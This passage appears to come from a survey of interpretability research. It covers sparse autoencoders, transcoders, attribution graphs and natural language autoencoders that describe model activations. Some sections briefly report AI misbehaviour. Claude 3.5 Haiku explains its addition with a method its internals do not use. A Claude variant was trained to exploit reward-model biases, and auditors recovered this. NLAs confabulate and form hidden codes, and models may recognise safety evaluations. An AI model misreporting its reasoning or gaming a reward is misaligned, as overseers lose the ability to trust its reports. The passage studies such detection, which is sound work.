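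A feature may not have a single effect, though. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that steering can work differently on different inputs, sometimes pushing the output in the opposite direction from the one intended. It proposes intervening on a feature in several contexts and measuring how consistent the effects are. If they are inconsistent, a label based on a few contexts would hold only for cases like those sampled, as would a label based on a few texts.

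### Using SAEs to study the data

None of this matters much to someone who wants to learn about a collection of texts. A curve in the activations that the model doesn't use is still a real pattern in the data, and a feature for red squares is still useful for finding red squares. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs in this way and states the difference: "we are interpreting data".

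Jiang and colleagues use a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and an existing SAE with 65,536 features, most of which already had labels. They pass each document through the reader and record each feature's highest activation. This gives a long list of properties that the document has or lacks. The documents can come from any source, including models whose activations are not public. For example, they compared answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and found that each generation acknowledged trade-offs more often than the last. This finding describes the answers but doesn't explain how any of the five models produced them.

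To compare two collections, they subtract the frequency of each feature in one from its frequency in the other. They tested this on film descriptions with known genres and on answers written in known tones. A language model rated how well the five largest differences matched the true one, giving 1 for the same property and 0.5 for a related one. The ratings averaged 0.75 for the film descriptions and 0.8 for the answers. They then compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models of the time and found that it clarified ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often. A separate language model confirmed this by reading the answers, so the result doesn't depend on the SAE's labels being right. Having a language model look for the differences directly cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences.

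They also searched for properties that unexpectedly occur together. In one test, they hid ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the correlations. A language model that read the same texts found the correlations only some of the time, and its answers changed with the order of the texts.

It still matters that the model processing the texts is trained. A random network would supply plenty of features, but mostly for single words, and the most useful features in this study describe how a text is written. When Jiang and colleagues searched for texts in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary search based on meaning returned a text *about* such loops, while the SAE search returned one that kept repeating "de la peur et". Some faults of SAEs do affect data analysis. A feature can fail to activate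 on texts that fit its label, and which features an SAE learns depends on its training data. In the search tests, the method worked best on texts similar to that data.

The study also gives a good example of how to move from a claim about data to a claim about a model. Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 examples from the dataset used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model. Features for maths, lists and mathematical formatting in the questions tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers. This odd combination arose because many answers to maths questions included the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that had generated the data.

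They now knew what was in the training data, but not whether Tulu-3 had learned it. They wrote new questions for Tulu-3 that varied in five properties, including whether the question had several parts and whether it featured a character. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it. Questions with several parts and a character triggered the phrase most reliably, even when they were about coding instead of maths.

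## Sparse stand-ins for a network's layers

A *transcoder* is a sparse stand-in for a layer. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it predicts the layer's output y from the input activation x instead of reconstructing x. Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the prediction, plus a sparsity penalty like an SAE's.

Researchers mostly build transcoders for a language model's *MLP layers*, which process each token separately with thousands of neurons. Attention layers move information between tokens. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why SAEs make MLP layers hard to trace. An SAE feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so tracing one feature's effect on the next means tracing it through all of those neurons. Transcoder features replace the neurons, so the direct effect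 of one feature on another's input is a product of weights.

Learning from a layer's output can also produce better features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test on a network whose true features the researchers knew. A transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE's.

But a transcoder can be wrong in a way that an SAE can't. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that an SAE with readable features and a small error is a valid description of what the activations contain, even if it does little to explain the computation. A transcoder describes the computation itself, and it can produce the right output by the wrong method, just as two different sorting algorithms can return the same list. It may then behave differently from the layer on new inputs. Each transcoder has to match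 the output of a single layer, so it has less room to diverge than a stand-in for a whole network would, but Olah shows that it still can.

### A feature for one data point

Olah's example extends the two-neuron network for |x| to a list of numbers. The layer computes

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

for each entry. In the training inputs, some entries are random numbers between −1 and 1 and the rest are zero. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns almost exactly the right features, one for the positive values of each entry and one for the negative values.

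Olah then made 5% of the inputs the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned an extra feature for it, which Olah calls a *datapoint feature*. It adds this to the output:

p · ReLU(k·(x1 + x2 + x3) − b)

With k = 2 and b = 5, for example, the ReLU gives 1 at p, because 2·3 − 5 = 1, and gives 0 whenever the three entries sum to 2.5 or less. The feature therefore detects p and outputs p.

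A transcoder learns a datapoint feature only if the point recurs in its training data and the training rewards sparsity. The correct solution needs three active features for p, whereas the datapoint feature can replace all three. For it to be the only active feature, the ordinary features for the first three entries must be off at p, and Olah found that training had rotated them until they were.

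Rotating them reduces accuracy on some other inputs. For example, ReLU(x1 − 0.6·x2 − 0.6·x3) outputs 0 at p and is correct when x1 is the only non-zero entry, but it returns 0.3 instead of 0 when x2 is −0.5 and the others are zero. The change is worthwhile only if p is common enough and the penalty for each active feature is large enough. This fits Olah's finding that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty controls whether datapoint features form.

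Real language models probably memorise some of their training data, and a datapoint feature would be correct in those cases. But in this example, the feature reflects how common p is in the data, and nothing in the layer corresponds to that.

### Comparing slopes

The transcoder and the layer give the same output at p but different outputs for nearby inputs. If x1 falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. With the example weights, the transcoder's all become 0.8, because its single active feature depends on the sum of the three entries.

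The *Jacobian* J of a layer is a table of slopes that gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. For the first three entries at p, the layer's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the transcoder's has a 2 in all nine places. Olah's proposed remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds a penalty on the difference to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²_F

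The subscript F means that we square every entry and add up the results, which here gives 3·1² + 6·2² = 27. Full Jacobians are too expensive to compute for a large layer, so Olah estimates the penalty from random directions v:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²_F = K · E_v ‖J_layer·v − J_transcoder·v‖²

K is a constant that depends on how one picks v. Suppose v changes one of the three inputs, chosen at random. For v = (1, 0, 0), the layer's outputs change by (1, 0, 0) and the transcoder's by (2, 2, 2), a squared distance of 9. The other two choices also give 9, so with K = 3 the estimate is 27 again.

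In the toy problem, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features for the first three entries stayed slightly rotated. Slopes are informative because a ReLU layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from the active neurons. Weights are harder to compare because one can reorder or rescale neurons without changing what the layer does.

Olah describes the work as very preliminary and notes two limits. A transcoder can achieve a spurious match by adding features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a real model. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large pattern for that feature and nine small ones that are side effects. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would also copy these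 side effects.

Comparing Jacobians also can't distinguish between two methods that compute the same function. One version of predictor A returns x1 directly and the other computes m + d, but both have the same Jacobian everywhere.

Transcoders for real models match the slopes poorly. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) found that in an 18-layer language model, the match appeared to get worse as transcoders grew. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. *Neuron features*, whose input and output weights closely match those of a single neuron in the layer, scored about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. When the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start, most of the features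 that reappeared were neuron features.

The low score is partly due to sparsity. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to at most 50 independent directions of change, while the layer can respond to many more. Keeping only the layer's own most active neurons gave a similar or only somewhat better score, even though those neurons are certainly part of the mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only very small changes to the input.

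They also built a stand-in from the layer's most active neurons and trained a linear correction for its output. It reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but using it in place of the layer changed the model's predictions less. So some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction but matters little to the model's behaviour.

### Several steps rewritten as one

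Language models often repeat and amplify the same information over many layers, so traces of their computation become long and repetitive. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shortens these traces with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder used only features in layer 1.

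The shorter trace can leave out things that happen in the model. With separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that the cross-layer trace can't show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that the stand-in can also drop a step that the answer depends on, which is a more serious problem.

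The demonstration uses a hand-built network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1. The network checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d.

1. The first layer has four neurons: ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), and the same two for c and d. Each pair of inputs that differ turns on one neuron, with a value of 1.
2. The second layer adds the four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

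The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a look-up table. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs with the answer 1 and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. An ordinary transcoder for the second layer, which received only that layer's input, did learn the second step.

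The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of each feature's concatenated output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2, while four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 4. The penalty therefore increases less when an active feature writes to more layers than when a new feature activates for an intermediate step.

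Readers of the study debated online whether the missing step matters. One asked for an input on which the stand-in and the network give different answers, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct prediction, since two people can agree on every new multiplication problem even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school.

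An idealised version of the look-up table illustrates Lange's point. It adds up four features, one for each input whose answer is 1, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). The table matches the two-layer network whenever all four input values are between −1 and 1, including fractions, so tests in that range can't distinguish the two. Their outputs can differ outside it. For the input (2, −1, 0, 0), the network returns 1 and the table returns 0.

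Intervening inside the network shows how it differs from the table, even on familiar inputs. For (1, −1, 1, −1), setting the first neuron's output to zero before it reaches the second layer changes the answer from 1 to 0, whereas the table has no intermediate step to change. Anyone who wants to monitor or edit an intermediate result needs to know whether one exists, even if the network and the table always give the same outputs.

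The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder accounted for nearly all of the traced contributions to the model's top prediction. Skipping steps would produce this pattern, but so would correctly merging repeated copies of a feature, which cross-layer transcoders are designed to do.

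In a more specific case, Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The cross-layer trace led mostly back to individual words, as if the model had memorised the text. The ordinary transcoders also contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features responded at the expected places in 11 of 20 new lists and in none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect in an invented licence.

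The model thus responds to these features well beyond the memorised text, and the cross-layer trace contained no counterpart to them. This doesn't prove that the model relies on them when it recites the licence, and the researchers accept that the ordinary transcoders could be adding a step that the model doesn't take. They suggest penalising each feature separately for every layer it writes to. A commenter who had tried this on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

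### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the best-known use of a cross-layer transcoder, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model answered 95. When asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but the trace shows two parallel paths instead.

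- An approximate path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gives a sum near 92.
- A last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gives a sum ending in 5.

The approximate sum and the last digit are together enough to find the answer. For example, if "near 92" means between 88 and 96, the only candidate ending in 5 is 95. The approximate path already accounts for the extra ten, so the model doesn't need a separate carry.

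Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer 95 both in the conversation and in the bare sum, and found the same kinds of feature in each. Switching methods to answer a question in words therefore doesn't explain the mismatch. They attribute it to training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through a different process, which need not produce the method it describes.

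To make such a trace, called an *attribution graph*, the researchers replace the model's MLP layers with transcoder features for one prompt. They keep the attention patterns fixed and add back whatever the features don't reconstruct, as unexplained *error nodes*. In their largest transcoder for Haiku, the average reconstruction error was 21.7%. The stand-in matches the model exactly on that prompt because the errors are added back, so the match doesn't show that the two work the same way. Each connection in the graph is a feature's activation multiplied by the weight linking it to a later feature.

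The researchers therefore tested the graph by changing features in Claude itself. They suppressed a feature by setting it to the negative of its usual value.

| Change | Original answer | New answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppress "ends in 6" in 36 + 59 | 95 | 98 |
| Suppress "ends in 9" in 36 + 59 | 95 | 91 |
| Replace "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" in a journal citation | 1995 | 1998 |

The 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But by the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, and it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns. The citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* is better evidence. The "6 + 9" feature was active there too, although the text contained no sum. Each volume's year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, and replacing the feature changed the last digit of the year as expected.

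A successful intervention is not always evidence for the graph. Lindsey and colleagues hold the MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer. Within that range, the transcoder's fixed weights determine the direct effect of one feature on another, so this effect must agree with the graph. Effects that pass through later layers can disagree with it, and the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

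Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs across 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. They then disturbed an 18-layer research model and its stand-in in the same way and compared the changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

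The new answers in the table don't rule out carrying. Both 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 are above 9, so a model that carried the one would also have kept the 9 in the tens place. A sharper test would replace "6 + 9" with a feature for "2 + 1". A model that carries would then answer 83, because 2 + 1 leaves nothing to carry, while a model that combines a sum near 92 with a last digit of 3 would answer 93. Suppressing the last-digit path in the existing experiments gives better evidence against carrying, because it left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. If that path supplied a carry, the approximate sum should have changed.

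Doubts about stand-in layers apply more strongly to the individual steps. A "6 + 9" feature looks like an entry in a look-up table, and training for sparsity favors such features. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* says the look-up account of addition is accurate "in some sense" but misses key structure. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, much as the modular-addition networks place them around circles, so that simple transformations can do the arithmetic. The separate features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 might then be pieces of one operation.

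Some intermediate step does seem necessary, however. Ameisen and colleagues consider a feature that adds up its inputs and turns on when the total passes a threshold. Suppose it turns on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for these two pairs add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four inputs are involved, so it must also turn on for at least one of those wrong pairs. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't be computed directly from the separate digits. This argument applies to neurons of the same form as well as to transcoder features, but it doesn't show that the intermediate step must be a look-up table.

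Shabalin and Piotrowski found a closer link between stand-in and model in Llama-3.1-8B. Another team had already identified 28 neurons in one layer that perform addition. Most of the transcoder features that wrote to the same part of the layer's output matched these neurons, and removing the matching features' contributions lowered accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%. In Llama, at least, the important features correspond to real parts of the layer. They studied an ordinary transcoder, though, so the result doesn't show whether a cross-layer transcoder skips steps in Claude's computation.

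Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the addition prompt. The interventions are good evidence that Claude's answer depends on separable information about the size of the sum and its last digit. Claude leaves this out when it explains how it got the answer. The number of steps on each path is much less certain, because the stand-in may have merged some of them and the graph does not show how attention selected the information it carried.

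## Descriptions of activations in plain English

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it did addition, its explanation did not match its activations. Some researchers therefore use a second language model, called a *reader* or *verbaliser*, to describe the *target* model's activations directly in English. Anyone can read these descriptions, but even an accurate one may describe the text the target was processing instead of what the target did with it.

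### Putting an activation into a prompt

A token's embedding is a list of numbers, like an activation. Researchers can therefore write a prompt that asks for a description and includes a placeholder token, then replace the placeholder's embedding with an activation from the target. The reader then continues the prompt as it would any other.

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods of this kind, can use an unmodified copy of the target as the reader. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the reader to answer questions about activations. Activation oracles add training tasks, such as predicting the words just before or after an activation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a training set of about a million examples, with activations from three layers of each target.

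Suppose the target reads a sentence about an athlete called Alice, and the reader writes that she plays tennis. The word "tennis" could come from any of three places:

- **The input.** The sentence mentions her racket, and the reader recovers this from the activation.
- **The reader's own knowledge.** The activation identifies Alice, and the reader learned about her tennis during its own training.
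- **The target's processing.** The target recalled that Alice plays tennis, and the activation carries that fact.

The last case is the only one in which the reader has found *privileged information*, which is available from a model's internal states but not from its input text alone.

### What a reader can answer without activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the questions in earlier evaluations required privileged information. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, the same language model received the input text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

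| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The best reader only matched the baseline on Llama 3 and did worse than the baseline on Ministral. The readers may still have used the activations, but a high score on these questions is not evidence of privileged information.

A reader could also use an activation just to work out what the input was. To test how well this works, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at one layer, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. This copy did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of fact, but worse on athletes' sports (0.76 compared with 0.84) and playing positions (0.58 compared with 0.66). *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this possibility, *text inversion*,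 as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

### Invented people

To separate the target's knowledge from the reader's, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned the target, but not the reader, on biographies and interviews of these people. In one version, the traits fitted the names, so the reader could often guess a person's country from their name. In another, they shuffled the traits between people. In the last, they made up the traits as well as the names. The scores are averages over the six traits.

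| Version | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traits fit the names | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled traits | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Made-up names and traits | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT scored almost nothing on the shuffled traits, even though they were ordinary words. Unfamiliar vocabulary therefore doesn't explain this failure, though it might explain why a reader fails on the made-up words in the last version. LIT's answers matched the original traits better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled traits, probably because it gives one answer per layer and is scored as correct if any of them is right.

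The researchers then reversed the setup by training the reader on invented people that the target had never encountered. A reader that reported only the target's knowledge should have failed. LIT answered correctly 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when the target had also learned about the people. Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, since each trait had at most ten options, but the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

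These results leave open whether readers can sometimes convey privileged information. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from the target that had information about the people, and the probe identified the traits only 18% to 38% of the time. The activations may therefore have held little of this information in an easily readable form.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training a reader such as LIT requires questions with known answers, and nobody has the answers for most of what happens inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need known answers. Like an SAE, a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) learns to rebuild activations, but from English text instead of feature strengths.

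1. The *verbaliser*, a copy of the target, receives an activation h and writes a description z.
2. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and returns an estimate ĥ.
3. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors. Researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

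1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always returning h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs that Anthropic trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never been given an activation in place of an embedding. The researchers gave the verbaliser and the reconstructor a *warm start*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. During later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to what it had learned from the summaries.

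Claude was given the text but not the activations, so its summaries are descriptions of the data and guesses about the model. The later training adds information from the activations, but as with an SAE, the training loss does not depend on whether the target model's later layers use that information.

### False but informative

NLA descriptions often contain *confabulations*, false statements that sound plausible. For example, an NLA given a passage about Korean history mentioned a historical source that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at several neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes.

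*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model checked each claim in the NLAs' descriptions against the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims.

The descriptions were still informative. A language model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. One source sentence gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified the text as giving someone's real name, but it supplied the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

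A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model. If a model is planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", a description that mentions a rabbit is correct even before the word appears.

### Evidence that the descriptions follow the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this case by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it would normally follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of Claude's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in the description, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation there.

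The edit changed the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, didn't change the rhyme. The successful edits show that the word "rabbit" corresponded to a direction that can affect the rhyme. But adding a direction for "mouse" might make Claude more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned the rhyme.

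Another experiment addresses this objection. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the activation's description and added the resulting difference to the activation. This made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it can't have worked by promoting a word. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

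Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state affects Claude's choice but question whether it is a belief about rewards. The added direction may work like an extra instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. They make a similar objection to tests of whether Claude recognises safety evaluations. In those tests, NLA descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test prompts than for real conversations, and less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic. A state that represents how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

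A more direct test of privileged information uses models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers, without retraining them, to twelve such models. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

Two other results make it unlikely that guessing from hints in the text fully explains how the word is recovered. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found the word far more often at the start of the model's reply, before the reply had given any hints, than anywhere else. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference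 to an NLA. If both models are given the same text, subtraction should remove much of what comes from the text alone. The NLA still recovered the word for most of the models.

Anthropic also had AI agents investigate a version of Claude that it had trained to exploit known biases in a *reward model*, the system that scores answers during training. Agents with an NLA could identify this as the cause of Claude's behavior without seeing the training data. But the NLA started as a copy of the altered Claude, so it started with the same knowledge of the biases. The result can still help an auditor find out what Claude has learned, but it is weaker evidence that Claude used this knowledge when it gave a particular answer.

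An NLA can reveal information about the input that the target model cannot report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group, historical period or native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained information that a more capable model could use.

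### Starting from false statements

A replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tested how much the warm start matters. For one version, the researchers asked Claude to write false statements related to each text instead of honest guesses. Claude later judged how many of the finished NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

| Warm start | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at end |
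| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The version that started on false statements ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the ordinary version, although more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. The ordinary version became less truthful as its reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues also found that confabulation rose as variance explained increased in three open models, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat in the models they studied.

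Reinforcement learning removes some kinds of bad text. When the researchers added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. The sentence took up space and was the same for every activation, so it could not help the reconstructor. False statements can help if they vary with the input. For example, Claude turned an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art into the false claim that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages, which still indicates the topic.

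The end of each description probably matters most. Claude's false statements usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA warm-started on only the final paragraph of each summary reached 0.67.

The replication used a small model and limited data, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is more truthful. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. That NLA explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either version in the table, so variance explained is a poor guide to how truthful an NLA is.

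### Identifying an activation without describing it

Suppose a verbaliser labels every French text German and every German text French. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it learns to return a French activation when given "German". The reconstruction error is the same as it would be with correct labels, because the loss depends only on how well the reconstructor recovers the activation from the text, and swapping the labels removes no information.

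Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. However, the swap would pass all three tests, because the French word for "German" has the same meaning.

Šekrst and Geld distinguish the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains what the state does. In their example, a description says that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and explains that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the word "sorry" to rebuild the state. In that case, deleting the explanation, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the reconstruction score much. A better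 test of the explanation would be to change the state and observe the model's answers.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, applied a similar test to individual claims in descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. He replaced one claim at a time with a false one and measured the effect on reconstruction. The change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases where a topic was known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on reconstruction, but hiding their content words made it much worse, so reconstruction seems to depend on the general topic rather than particular facts.

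In small artificial tasks where he knew the correct description, Dingeto found codes much like the French and German swap in all five runs with standard training. The reconstructor relied on certain false words. Between 53% and 89% of these words affected its result, compared with 8% to 23% for a separately trained reconstructor, because the words had acquired a meaning shared only by the model that wrote the descriptions and its original reconstructor.

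### New training objectives

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the squared error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description correctly indicates that it is horizontal. That rules out half the options, but the remaining two average to zero. Any estimate of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the description, so the verbaliser gets no reward for this useful information.

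Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original. The table compares the two methods on the share of claims that the source text does not support and on how often a language model could classify the text from the description alone.

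| Target | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification, standard NLA | Classification, Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made the descriptions more truthful at little cost to their usefulness, but most claims still had no support.

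Bazzani and Mossing directly reward an NLA for true claims during the last 50 training steps, using a language model judge to compare its descriptions with the text and with several possible continuations. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, whereas applying the reward throughout training made them vague. The judge gives no credit for claims about the model's inner state, because it cannot check them, so the reward improves the accuracy of claims about the text without testing claims about the model's reasoning.

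Dingeto's method, RECAP, instead trains the target model to keep chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read, so that researchers can check a description against the probe. The codes disappeared in the artificial tasks. In the pretrained model Pythia-160M, new verbalisers described the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, but a probe could reliably distinguish their true claims from false ones. The method helps only with facts that researchers chose in advance, and only if they can train the target model.

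### Predicting what the target will do

A good explanation of behaviour should help someone predict how the behaviour would change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether readers could do this for unusual behaviour from ordinary models. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread what a function called randomNum(max, min) returns in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

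Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE than with the conversation alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This result concerns reading activations without intervening on them, and some effects of the edit may be impossible to predict without trying it. The result is also consistent with the success on secret words, because a hidden word is unrelated to the prompt and so stands out in a description. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, so the reader has to report how the model used it.

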